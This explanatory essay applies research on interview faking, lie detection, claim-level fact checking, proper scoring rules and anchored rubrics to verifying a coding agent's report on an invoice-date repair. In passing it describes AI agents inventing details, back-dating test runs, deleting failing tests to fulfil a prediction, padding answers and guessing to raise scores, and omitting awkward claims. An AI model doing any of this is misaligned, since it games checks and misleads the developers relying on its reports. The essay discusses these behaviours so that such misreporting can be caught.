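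Earlier experiments with students and paid volunteers found larger effects, between .43 and .80. The government applicants were competing for real jobs, and all of them had read a warning that the employer might verify their answers and reject or dismiss anyone who lied. The warning may already have reduced exaggeration.

A lower score isn't necessarily more honest. One of the regular questions on the test asked how often the applicant had recently read about other cultures. Unless applicants answered "never", they had to list the cultures and what they had read. Some may choose a lower answer to avoid the writing, or because they can't remember an example. The researchers had no later performance ratings to compare with the answers.

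Schmitt and colleagues (2003) found that requiring elaboration lowered scores considerably but made no practical difference to criterion-related validity. This can happen if everyone's score falls by a similar amount, because the ranking then stays the same. An employer choosing between applicants would gain little, but a developer who wants to know whether a single statement is true could still benefit from less exaggeration.

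The government applicants could see before they chose an answer that they would have to support it, whereas the interviewer asked the students in the practice interviews for more only after they had answered. This suggests putting the request for evidence in the original question, although neither experiment varied the timing, and one measured the level of the scores while the other measured admitted faking.

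A warning alone is less dependable. Kluger and Colella (1993), in *Beyond the Mean Bias*, warned 214 of 429 applicants for a nurse's assistant job against faking. The warning made answers less extreme on questions where the desirable answer was obvious, but did not change the average answer on the other questions. The three experiments in *Thou Shalt not Lie!* tested several countermeasures against faking in interviews, including warnings, and none reduced faking or the intention to fake.

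### What different probes ask for

Levashina's 2014 review predicts that candidates would fake less if interviewers used probes that verify, quantify or raise the difficulty of a question. Nobody had tested this prediction at the time.

| Type of probe | Example | What the interviewer gains |
|---|---|---|
| General | "Could you please elaborate?" | More talk, on whatever the applicant chooses |
| Verifying | "Who can verify your accomplishments?" | A witness or record to consult |
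| Quantifying | "How many members were in your team?" | A number that a record could contradict |
| Raising difficulty | "What would you do if this course of action does not work?" | An answer that the applicant is less likely to have rehearsed |

A verifying probe helps a checker most directly because it asks where to look. A quantifying probe helps if someone recorded the number. Making the question harder may defeat a memorised answer, but the new answer is still hypothetical, so it may be no easier to check. "Can you give me an example?" falls between the general and the verifying probe. It can draw out a specific story, as the storytelling experiments showed, but it doesn't ask for a witness or a record.

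Probing can also undo some of the benefits of a structured interview. If interviewers improvise probes, they ask different applicants for different things. In a 1969 experiment that Levashina and colleagues cite, interviewers agreed more closely when they were not allowed to probe. Until there is better evidence, the review recommends neutral probes that the employer has planned in advance and that don't hint at the desired answer. It also recommends treating applicants equally and probing only when an answer is clearly inadequate or off track, or when the applicant is shy.

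### Do liars avoid details that someone could check?

Psychologists who study lie detection have tested a related idea, the verifiability approach, which Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher introduced in 2014. They reasoned that liars would prefer details that nobody can check, because an account with few details sounds evasive but any detail an investigator could check might expose the lie. In an example from *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022), a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen during a burglary gives the police less to check than one who says she was on the number 25 bus.

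A coder applies the approach by marking each detail in a statement that describes what the person did or perceived, where, and when. The coder then counts how many of the marked details involve an identifiable witness, a document or a recording. The coder does not contact the witness or watch the recording, so the count measures how much an investigator could check, not how much is true.

Interviewers can use an "information protocol", which tells people beforehand that someone will check their statements for verifiable details. This should help honest people more than liars, because an honest person can add a receipt or the name of a friend. In one of the original studies, truth-tellers who got this warning gave an average of 17.86 checkable details, while liars who got it gave 7.04 (d = 1.14).

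In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) repeated that study in Amsterdam. They sent 34 people to steal and copy a statistics exam, while another 38 went about their usual business on campus. Everyone then wrote a statement claiming to be innocent. Honest participants gave 7.18 checkable details on average and thieves gave 3.76 (d = .50, less than half the original effect). Counting all details separated the two groups better (d = .80). The same was true of the original data, so picking out the checkable details may add work without improving detection.

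Two meta-analyses from 2021 found average effects close to that of the replication. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021) pooled 20 studies covering 1,532 people and found a Hedges' g, a version of d adjusted for small samples, of .42. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) pooled 28 comparisons and found a d of .49. Neither found clear evidence that liars give more uncheckable details.

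An effect of .49 is too small for judging individuals. Suppose half of the statements are lies, and the number of checkable details follows a bell curve among both the lies and the true statements. A judge who believed only the statements with more checkable details than the midpoint between the two averages would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The effect was also smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible, as every job applicant does.

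The information protocol doesn't always help. Palena and colleagues found that the difference in checkable details between honest people and liars depended on whether interviewers had used the protocol. But in a study by Jupe and colleagues (2017) at an international airport, that difference was small (d = .28), and the protocol had no detectable effect on it. People may not believe the warning. In Amsterdam, only 46% of participants thought the interviewer was likely to check their details.

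The evidence also comes from a small circle of researchers. Verschuere and colleagues cite a review of 13 published reports on the approach, all with at least one of its three inventors as an author. Brennen and Magnussen add that most of the studies are too small, that the inventors co-wrote many of those with the largest effects, and that nobody has tested the approach in the field. Both meta-analyses call for more replications, and the second asks for independent ones. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, already offers interviewers a guide to the technique, *A short guide to aid in deception detection*.

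Brennen and Magnussen recommend comparing what people say with independent evidence instead. The interviewer first asks for a free account and introduces the evidence late and gradually. For example, if a suspect claims to have been on the number 25 bus, the police can check this against footage from the bus, but she could have fitted her story to the footage if they had mentioned it first.

### What changes when an AI system answers

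The verifiability approach assumes that inventing a checkable detail is risky. An AI system can write an exact time or the name of a test as easily as a vague phrase, and inventing one carries no risk for it unless its training penalises false details. The false word counts in OpenAI's chef letter are one example, and the models in *Failure-Transparent Agents* often invented details after a tool had failed. The number of precise details in an AI system's report is therefore a poor sign of its honesty.

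Asking for details is useful if someone then checks some of them. Suppose a report contains ten details, three of which are false. A developer who checks two at random has a 53% chance of finding at least one false detail, and one who checks four has an 83% chance. The developer should choose which details to check after the agent has answered, because an agent that knows which ones will be checked could get those right and be careless with the others.

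A developer can also tell the agent that someone will check its answer, as in the information protocol. The results on people can't show whether this would work on an AI agent. The warning might lead the agent to say where its evidence is, which would be useful even if it didn't make the agent more honest. Developers could also recreate the liar's dilemma during training by checking a sample of details and reducing the agent's reward for false ones.

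Other methods, like the paired questions about which of the 52 tests ran, look for contradictions within the answers. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also lists cross-examination by a second model and apparently unrelated questions asked to expose inconsistencies.

*RogueAI* (2026) describes a game that could test different follow-up questions. A detective questions two AI systems and decides which one is guilty of a crime. Each system is secretly assigned to be truthful or deceitful and is told that whichever one the detective finds guilty will be shut down permanently. This gives even the truthful system a reason to sound convincing, much like the incentive that weakened the verifiability effect in people. Researchers could have some detectives ask for elaboration and others ask for facts they can look up, then compare how often each group identifies the guilty system.

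Follow-up questions can also make a model change a correct answer. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) compared three kinds of follow-up. One model kept 63.8% of its correct answers after an open-ended question, 63.1% after a misleading one and 92.2% after the third kind. For DeepSeek, the figures were 56.6%, 69.1% and 61.1%. Neutral wording is therefore not enough to keep answers stable, and a follow-up that rarely changes one model's correct answers may often change another's.

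Repeating the challenge can lower accuracy further. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested two small, older models, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on mathematics questions with repeated follow-ups. Accuracy fell by about 5% with the mildest follow-up and about 12% with the most adversarial one. The researchers suspect that the models were unsure of some answers and kept switching between right and wrong ones.

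Agents describing their own work may be more consistent than models answering mathematics questions, because they can consult the log. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that the latest answer is a correction. If an agent first reports 38 passing tests and then 40 after the developer asks "Are you sure?", the developer should keep both answers and compare them with the log. Asking for something new, such as the names of the tests that failed, would be better than asking whether the agent is sure.

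### Probes for the invoice report

In *A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview*, Levashina and Campion argue that faking depends on candidates' capacity, willingness and opportunity to fake. A developer can't easily reduce an agent's capacity to write a plausible report, but can reduce its opportunity to fake one by asking for specific facts, which leave little room for vague claims.

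Suppose the coding agent reports, "I ran the tests after my last edit. Two failed for unrelated reasons, and month-end invoices now show the right date." The developer has prepared three neutral probes:

| Probe | Type | How the developer can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is the record of that test run, and what time did the run start? If there is no record, write 'none'." | Verifying | Open the record and compare the time with that of the last edit |
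| "For each failed test, what result did the test expect, and what result did the program give? If you did not look, write 'not examined'." | Quantifying | Read the two results in the log |
| "What date does the program print on an invoice issued on 29 February 2028? Say whether you created this invoice or are predicting the result." | Raising difficulty | Create the invoice |

The second probe checks the agent's claim that the failures were unrelated. If a failed test expected 31 January and got 1 February, the failure concerns dates. The third uses a leap day, which a fix written for ordinary months might get wrong. All three let the agent admit that it did not do something, without suggesting which answer the developer would prefer.

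A leading question such as "The two failures have nothing to do with your change, do they?", by contrast, supplies a convenient explanation, and the agent can agree without having looked at either test. The reply "No, they are unrelated" would only repeat the agent's original claim, yet hearing it twice might reassure the developer. Asking "Are you sure the failures are unrelated?" may instead lead the agent to give up a correct explanation just because the developer seems to doubt it.

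The developer should write the probes before reading the report and use the same ones for every repair of this kind. If the developer probes only suspicious reports, the agent may treat any probe as a sign that it has made a mistake. The developer can use the rewinding method of Guan and colleagues to ask each probe from the point just after the report, so that one probe doesn't hint at how to answer the next.

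Unlike a job applicant, a coding agent can also do the work between questions. When the developer asks for the record of a test run, an agent that never ran the tests might run them now and present the result as an earlier one. The developer can prevent this by switching off the agent's tools while it answers, or detect it by comparing times. If the developer asked at 14:15 and the log shows that the tests started at 14:20, the results may be good evidence about the program, but only an earlier log entry would support the agent's claim that it had already run the tests.

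## Dividing an answer into claims with sources and probabilities

A single answer often mixes true and false claims. Suppose the coding agent in the invoice case reports:

"I rewrote the date function, which was badly designed. It now handles month-end invoices correctly. Then I ran 40 of the 52 tests. Two failed, but they look unrelated. Customers won't see any more wrong dates."

A developer can't mark this whole report true or false. Researchers who measure the accuracy of AI models have the same problem with long answers, so they divide each answer into single claims and compare each claim with evidence.

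### From a long answer to a list of claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) broke AI-written biographies into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Annotators looked up each fact in Wikipedia, and a model's score was the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. About 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so rating whole sentences would often have hidden which facts were supported.

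It isn't obvious how far to split an answer. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but could be split further, even down to "California exists". Splitting too far can also count the same fact several times. SAFE, a method from Wei et al. (2024), split a statement about one museum into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. For the invoice report, it is sensible to stop at claims that one observation could settle, such as "two tests failed".

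Each claim then has to make sense out of context. For example, "Two failed" becomes "Two of the 40 tests that the agent ran after its last edit failed." Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is just "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker may find that he opposes regulating AI and wrongly reject the claim.

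To find out how often this matters, they checked each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all the missing context added. With evidence from Google, adding the context changed the verdict for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the extraction method.

Some sentences remain ambiguous even in context. "They look unrelated" could mean that the failures have nothing to do with dates, or that the agent's edit did not cause them. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, discards a sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on its meaning. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a similar outcome, "Cannot be decontextualized". A developer would do better to ask the agent what it meant.

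The next step is to separate checkable claims from the rest. SAFE extracted nearly everything, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) responded with *VERISCORE*, which keeps only claims about a single event or state, together with details such as the time and place. In the invoice report, "badly designed" would be dropped because it is an opinion. Claimify selects the checkable content before splitting sentences into claims, and can remove an opinion from a sentence while keeping the fact.

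Finally, a person or model compares each claim with evidence. SAFE makes five Google searches per claim, while VeriScore makes one and reads up to ten results. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against such results, the evidence supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and was inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so the label usually means that the evidence was inconclusive. By contrast, if a complete log of an agent's commands contains no test command, the agent's claim to have run the tests is false.

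### How often the methods make mistakes

Metropolitansky and Larson ran several extraction methods with the same language model on answers from Microsoft's Copilot.

| Method | Extracted claims that follow from the text | Checkable information captured | Uncheckable information left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |

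VeriScore rarely misstated the text but missed almost half of the checkable information. If a developer used it on an agent's report, a false statement could go unchecked because VeriScore left it off the list of claims.

The verdicts can be wrong too. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A rejected claim may therefore still be correct and is worth checking again. *EAVer* (2026), a newer checking system, treats wrongly accepting an unsupported claim as a more serious mistake than wrongly rejecting a supported one, which suits a developer deciding whether to release a program.

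A score for supported claims means little without the name of the source used to check them. Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods, but the choice of evidence made a larger difference than any of them. When they checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers.

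Splitting a claim into smaller ones isn't always worthwhile. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tested splitting on short claims that came with their evidence. Checking each claim whole was slightly more accurate than the best splitting method with one model (86.2 against 85.9 on a 100-point scale) and clearly more accurate with another (87.6 against 83.5). After splitting, mistakenly rejecting one part is enough to reject the whole claim. A short claim such as "38 of the 40 tests passed" is probably best checked whole.

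TriQua also gives partial credit. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", it scores the population, the year and the exclusion separately, whereas VeriScore would reject the whole claim if the year were wrong. Partial credit brought the scores closer to human ratings of biographies, but it could mislead a developer if the agent reports that 38 tests passed after its last edit when they actually ran before it. The count would be right, but it would no longer describe the delivered program. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) is stricter and gives no credit for supporting details when the main claim is wrong.

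### Why rewarding accuracy alone favours vague answers

If "the invoice shows 31 January" is true, then "the invoice shows a date in January" is also true. The vaguer claim is therefore at least as likely to be right, so scoring a system only on accuracy encourages vague answers. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) measured this trade-off between accuracy and precision on factual questions and found that models could give true answers more often by being less precise.

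Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also raise its FActScore by stating fewer facts, because the score measures only precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, the model with the highest precision had been trained with a method that shortened its biographies to about a sentence, with an average of 0.6 claims each.

SAFE introduced a score that also rewards quantity. Let T be the number of claims in an answer, S the number that the evidence supports, and K a target for how many supported claims a good answer should contain. Precision P is S/T. Recall R is S/K, up to a maximum of 1. The score, called F1@K, is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low:

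F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

With a target of 20 supported claims, an answer that makes 4 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of .20, so its F1 is .33. An answer that makes 20 claims, 16 of them supported, scores higher despite its four unsupported claims, because its precision and recall are both .80, which gives an F1 of .80.

That result depends on the target. The short answer scores higher whenever the target is below 5. With a target of 4, for example, the short answer would score 1 and the long one .89. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 with a target of 64 claims and 66.4 with a target of 178.

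Researchers often set K from the answers they are comparing. Song and colleagues used the median number of claims per answer, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used the median number of supported claims. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 28 would score .43 if K were 28 and .60 if K were 12. Adding another model to the comparison can also change the median, and Amatya and colleagues found that such changes shifted the scores of identical answers by more than .1. Liu and colleagues consider the choice of K too subjective and measure only precision, which again favors short answers.

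A developer who asks for specific facts has less need to guess how many parts a complete answer should have. If the question asks for the test command, three counts and the date on one invoice, the target is five.

F1 can also reward guessing. When an answer has fewer supported claims than the target, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding one more claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current F1. A system with an F1 of .80 would therefore gain by adding a claim with only a 45% chance of being supported. This may be acceptable in an encyclopedia article that someone will edit, but a developer wouldn't want such guesses in a test report.

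### Padding with trivial claims

A system can reach the target without guessing by adding claims that nobody would dispute. The answer with 4 supported claims would score a perfect 1 if it included 16 more like "the billing program is software". *Core* (2024) shows that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Its remedy is to count only claims that are informative and different from one another.

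Models can learn to pad during training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewarded a model for precision, and its answers won 43.5% of comparisons with those of the original model. When the researchers also rewarded detail, precision and the number of supported facts both rose, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the model was adding true, general statements that had little to do with the question. Rewarding precision together with relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%.

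Amatya and colleagues tried a similar reward with a tenth as much training, and 36% of the resulting biographies still contained supported but irrelevant claims. Removing these claims automatically is risky. When the researchers used a language model as a relevance filter, 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. If a developer lists the required facts in advance, extra claims don't increase the reward, so a filter is less necessary.

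### Leaving a claim out

Whether a system benefits from answering "I don't know" depends on the scoring. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, the system should always guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, instead subtracts a point for a wrong answer and gives zero for "I don't know". A system that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above 50%.

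A designer can set a different threshold. One of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when 2p − (1 − p) is greater than 1, so p must be above two thirds.

In the autumn 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, and had a net score of 46. This implies that it answered about 22% wrong, so when it lacked the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. When Gemini 4 Argon did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one only 4% of the time. A developer deciding whether to trust a stated answer needs both the accuracy and the rate of wrong answers.

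A system's wording is a poor substitute for an explicit "I don't know". *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged ones were still wrong 40.2% of the time, so the lack of a hedge is little reason to trust an answer. When a question left out what it was referring to, the models stated an assumption or mentioned the gap in only 5.7% of the answers they attempted.

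A system that is unsure of a precise answer can give a broader one instead of refusing. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) describes a way to train models to do this, using how consistently a model answers a question to choose the level of detail. For example, an agent that has lost part of its log might report that "at least 30 tests ran". A developer can still check this, and it is more useful than no answer or an invented number.

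### Quotations and citations

A citation shows the checker where to look. An exact quotation with a page or line number makes the search quicker, because a simple program can confirm that the words appear there. Checking a whole source is slow. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that two postgraduate students took around ten hours to extract and check about 120 claims in answers to research questions, since they first had to understand the papers.

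A source may contain the words an answer attributes to it and still be wrong. Min and colleagues describe an answer stating that the film *Kick* had brought its director "various debutant director awards". Wikipedia contained that statement, but a table elsewhere on Wikipedia listed only one award, and the news article cited for the statement did not support it.

A genuine quotation can also be about something other than the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a text that describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If an extractor shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a checker could find a genuine quotation about a John Miller who designs buildings. Both statements are true, but the quotation isn't evidence for the original one. In the invoice case, the line "38 passed, 2 failed" may be in the log but come from a run before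 the last edit.

In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time. A checker who confirmed only that the paper exists would have accepted the claim.

Fan and colleagues measured how common this is. They asked models difficult questions about law, medicine, research and coding, told them to cite sources, and had an automatic judge open and read the sources. For the research questions, the table gives the share of claims that failed each check.

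| Model | Wrong or missing source | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search cut the rate of wrong or missing sources by roughly four fifths for both models. It cut the rate of unsupported content by about two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5 but by less than a third for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and unsupported content remained much the more common problem for both. One reason may be that the models couldn't directly open PDFs, the format of many papers, so they might cite a suitable paper but get its details wrong. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of its decisions about content, so the exact rates are uncertain. The questions were also deliberately hard, and stronger models have appeared since,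 but the results show why a checker should read the cited passage and not just confirm that the link works.

For an important claim, a developer could ask for the quotation, its exact location and a sentence explaining how the quotation supports the claim. The checker should then read the surrounding paragraph or, if the source is a log, the start time and version of the run.

### Predictions that a later event can settle

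A checkable prediction needs an event, a date, a probability and a source that will show whether the event happened. Nobody can check "Customers won't see any more wrong dates" today, and the sentence doesn't specify when anyone could. The agent could instead write, "There is a 70% probability that every invoice issued on 31 January 2027 will show that date. You can check this in the invoice archive on 1 February 2027."

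If one of the invoices shows the wrong date, the prediction has failed, but the 70% may still have been reasonable. Testing probabilities takes many predictions. Out of 100 independent predictions at 70%, about 70 should come true, and anything from 61 to 79 would be unremarkable.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of such predictions. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a system believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability r. Its expected loss is:

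.7 × (1 − r)² + .3 × r²

If the system believes a claim is 70% likely to be true and reports 70%, its expected loss is .7 × .09 + .3 × .49, or .21. If it reports 90%, the expected loss is .7 × .01 + .3 × .81, or .25. Reporting 50% also gives .25. For any reported probability r, the expected loss is .21 + (r − .7)², so reporting anything other than its real belief increases the system's expected loss.

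A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking scores lack it. If the loss were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome instead of the squared difference, the same system's expected loss would be .42 if it reported 70% but only .30 if it reported 100%, so it would learn to claim certainty.

A proper scoring rule encourages a system to report what it believes, but those beliefs may still be inaccurate. A system can also get an excellent score by predicting only easy events, so the developer should choose the events. An agent that predicts that no tests will fail could make the prediction true by deleting the failing tests, so it should not be able to alter the evidence used to check its predictions.

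AI systems have become good at forecasting public events. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the site's seasonal cup for the first time.

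ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by .017 Brier points and projected that the systems would catch up around November 2026. By July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them. But according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, only a fraction of the questions have been settled, and these are mostly short-term or generated from databases.

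An agent that forecasts public events well may still forecast its own work badly. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested were poor at predicting their own behaviour. A developer would need to collect an agent's predictions about its repairs and score them separately.

### The invoice report as a table

The developer can ask the agent to replace its paragraph with a list of claims, each with a place to check it.

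| Claim | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| The agent changed the function that dates invoices. | Comparison of the code before and after the repair |
| In the delivered version, an invoice created on 31 January shows 31 January. | Saved test invoice, with the version number |
| The agent ran 40 of the 52 tests after its last edit. | Start time and list of tests in the log; time of the last edit |
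| 38 tests passed and 2 failed. | Last line of that run: "38 passed, 2 failed" |
| Cause of the two failures: not examined. | Expected and actual results for both tests in the log |
| Every invoice issued on 31 January 2027 will show that date (probability 70%). | Invoice archive on 1 February 2027 |

The revised answer omits the opinion about the old function because it wouldn't affect the developer's decision. It replaces "They look unrelated" with an admission that the agent did not look, which tells the developer what to examine next. The prediction covers real invoices, not only the one the agent created.

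Asking the agent for the table directly avoids some of the errors an extraction program would make, such as VeriScore's tendency to miss checkable information. But the agent could leave out an awkward claim, so the developer should choose the required rows before the agent fills in the table.

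## Rating answers against described examples

A developer who collects reports from hundreds of repairs needs a consistent way to score them. If two developers rate the same report from 1 to 5, one may give it a 4 because it describes a lot of testing, and the other a 2 because it doesn't give the location of the test log. An anchored rating scale reduces such disagreements by describing the kind of answer that earns each score.

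### Building an anchored scale

In 1963 the psychologists P. C. Smith and L. M. Kendall proposed a way to write such scales for rating people at work. Byerly (2021), in *Will the Number of Behavioral Anchors Increase Rater Accuracy in Performance Evaluations?*, sets out the five steps:

1. The designers collect incidents in which someone did the job very well or very badly.
2. They group the incidents under a few qualities, such as patience or accuracy.
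3. A panel of people who know the job sorts the incidents under those qualities again. The designers drop incidents that the panel doesn't place consistently.
4. The panel rates how effective the behaviour in each remaining incident was. The designers drop incidents whose ratings vary too much.
5. The designers choose some of the surviving incidents as examples and place them on the scale.

Suppose five panel members rate two ways of dealing with an angry customer on a scale from 1 to 7. One clerk refunds the postage and phones the next day to apologise, and the panel gives this 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the incident can illustrate a score of 6. Another clerk apologises and fetches the manager. Some members consider this sensible and others think the clerk is avoiding the problem, so the ratings are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, with a standard deviation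 of about 2.1. According to Byerly, designers using a seven-point scale typically keep only incidents with a standard deviation of 1.5 or less, so they would drop the second incident.

Its average of 4.4 would have put it near the middle of the scale, where examples are often missing. Byerly cites two reasons for this gap from Hauenstein and colleagues (2010). People asked for incidents tend to supply extreme ones, and raters agree less about average behaviour.

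Writing anchors takes time and money. In *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017) asked 68 people online to answer interview questions about social skills, and found the answers good enough to build scales for 12 questions. A developer could collect answers from an AI system much more cheaply, and could make the missing middle examples by deleting details from a good report one at a time.

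### How much anchors help interviewers

Taylor and Small (2002), in *Asking applicants what they would do versus what they did do*, compared past-behaviour interviews that used anchored scales with others that did not. Levashina and colleagues report that the comparison covered 19 studies. The average validity was .35 with anchored scales and .26 without them, and interrater reliability was .77 with them and .73 without. With a correlation of .35, about 61 of every 100 applicants in the top half on interview scores would be in the better half of performers, compared with about 58 at .26.

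The closer agreement between raters explains little of this difference. Validity rises with the square root of the scores' reliability, so raising reliability from .73 to .77 would lift a validity of .26 only to:

.26 × √(.77 / .73) = .267

That leaves about .08 of the .09 gap to explain. Levashina and colleagues suggest that anchors also make the scores more relevant to the job by describing behaviour the job requires. An interviewer with good anchors may pay less attention to an applicant's charm and more to what the applicant did about the late parcel.

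But Taylor and Small compared different studies rather than the same interviews scored in two ways. An employer who takes the trouble to write anchors may also analyse the job more carefully, write better questions or train its interviewers, and any of these could raise validity. With only 19 studies, chance could also explain some of the gap. The figures are a reason to expect anchors to help, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

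Anchors also complicate the comparison of question types. When both types were rated on anchored scales, Taylor and Small estimated a validity of .63 for past-behaviour questions and .47 for situational ones, a much larger lead than in the uncorrected averages.

Levashina and colleagues also review two studies that tested the scales more directly. Maurer (2002) found that anchored scales improved raters' agreement and accuracy, and that job experts using them rated answers no better than non-experts. Reilly and colleagues (2006) found that anchored scales made ratings less prone to bias about an applicant's disability. Ratings showed less of this bias on a five-point scale with an anchor at every point than on one with anchors only at the top and bottom, or with none.

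Research on rating employees' performance has been less encouraging. Hoffman (2012) notes that researchers have considered the results disappointing, despite a very large literature on the design of these scales. Scales can also work less well when an organisation borrows them. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed*, raters agreed with each other slightly more when using a borrowed anchored scale than when using a simple numbered one, but they were also more lenient and less able to tell good performers from poor ones. The raters had not helped to write the scale, and some of the anchors may not have suited their workplace.

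### Choosing the anchors

Adding more anchors doesn't clearly make ratings more accurate. Byerly had people rate six university lecturers on a five-point scale with examples at either three or all five points, and found no significant difference in accuracy. *Does Defining More Anchors on Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales Increase Rater Accuracy* made the same comparison for job interviews, using videos of an applicant for a professor's job. Five examples reduced overrating and underrating, but accuracy was no better on the other measures. The best reason to anchor every point is still the resistance to bias that Reilly's team found.

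An anchor can be a sample answer, such as "My work ethic helped set the standard for others", or a general description of such answers. Levashina and colleagues consider it an open question which is better. Sample answers can't cover everything an applicant might say, while a description leaves the interviewer to decide whether a particular answer fits it.

*Developing Behavior-Based Rating Scales for Performance Assessments* (Paul, Graef and Saathoff, 2012) recommends using descriptions rather than specific examples as anchors. With specific examples, a rater who has seen a clerk do one thing has to guess whether the same clerk would do what the anchor describes. The paper also advises designers to vary the same feature across all levels. If a low score depends on how often the clerk apologises and a high score on how well, a clerk whose apologies are frequent but poor fits both. Raters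 also need to know whether an answer must have all the features listed at a level or just one of them.

Examples can also distort ratings. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* (1987), 180 people watched recorded lectures and rated them. The researchers took the examples on the scales from the recordings, but chose moments that were unusually good or bad for that lecture. The ratings moved towards the examples. A lecturer who gave one muddled explanation in an otherwise clear lecture would lose marks if the scale happened to describe that explanation.

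The bias was about as strong when people read the scale after the lecture as when they read it before. The researchers concluded that the examples probably distorted what people remembered, not what they noticed while watching. If so, a judge who keeps an AI system's report open while scoring it may be less prone to this bias, but no one seems to have tested this. An AI judge could still match one striking phrase in a report to one of the scale's examples and ignore the rest of the report.

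### Rubrics for AI answers

AI researchers call a set of scoring criteria a rubric. The simplest kind is a checklist, where the judge answers yes or no to each criterion. A designer can also give the criteria different weights, or describe several levels of quality, as in an anchored interview scale.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. A rubric for the invoice report could use the same weights:

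| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The report states how many tests failed | 1.0 |
| The report gives the location of the test log | 0.7 |
| The report states how long the tests took | 0.3 |
| The report claims no result that is missing from the log | 0.9 |

On a plain checklist, a report that omits only the number of failures scores 3 out of 4, the same as a report that omits only the duration. If each score is instead the weight of the included items divided by the total weight of 2.9, the two reports score .66 and .90. The weights reflect what matters to the developer, but they also let an agent make up for hiding the failures by reporting everything else. If the developer must know the number of failures, they should reject any report that omits it, whatever its total score.

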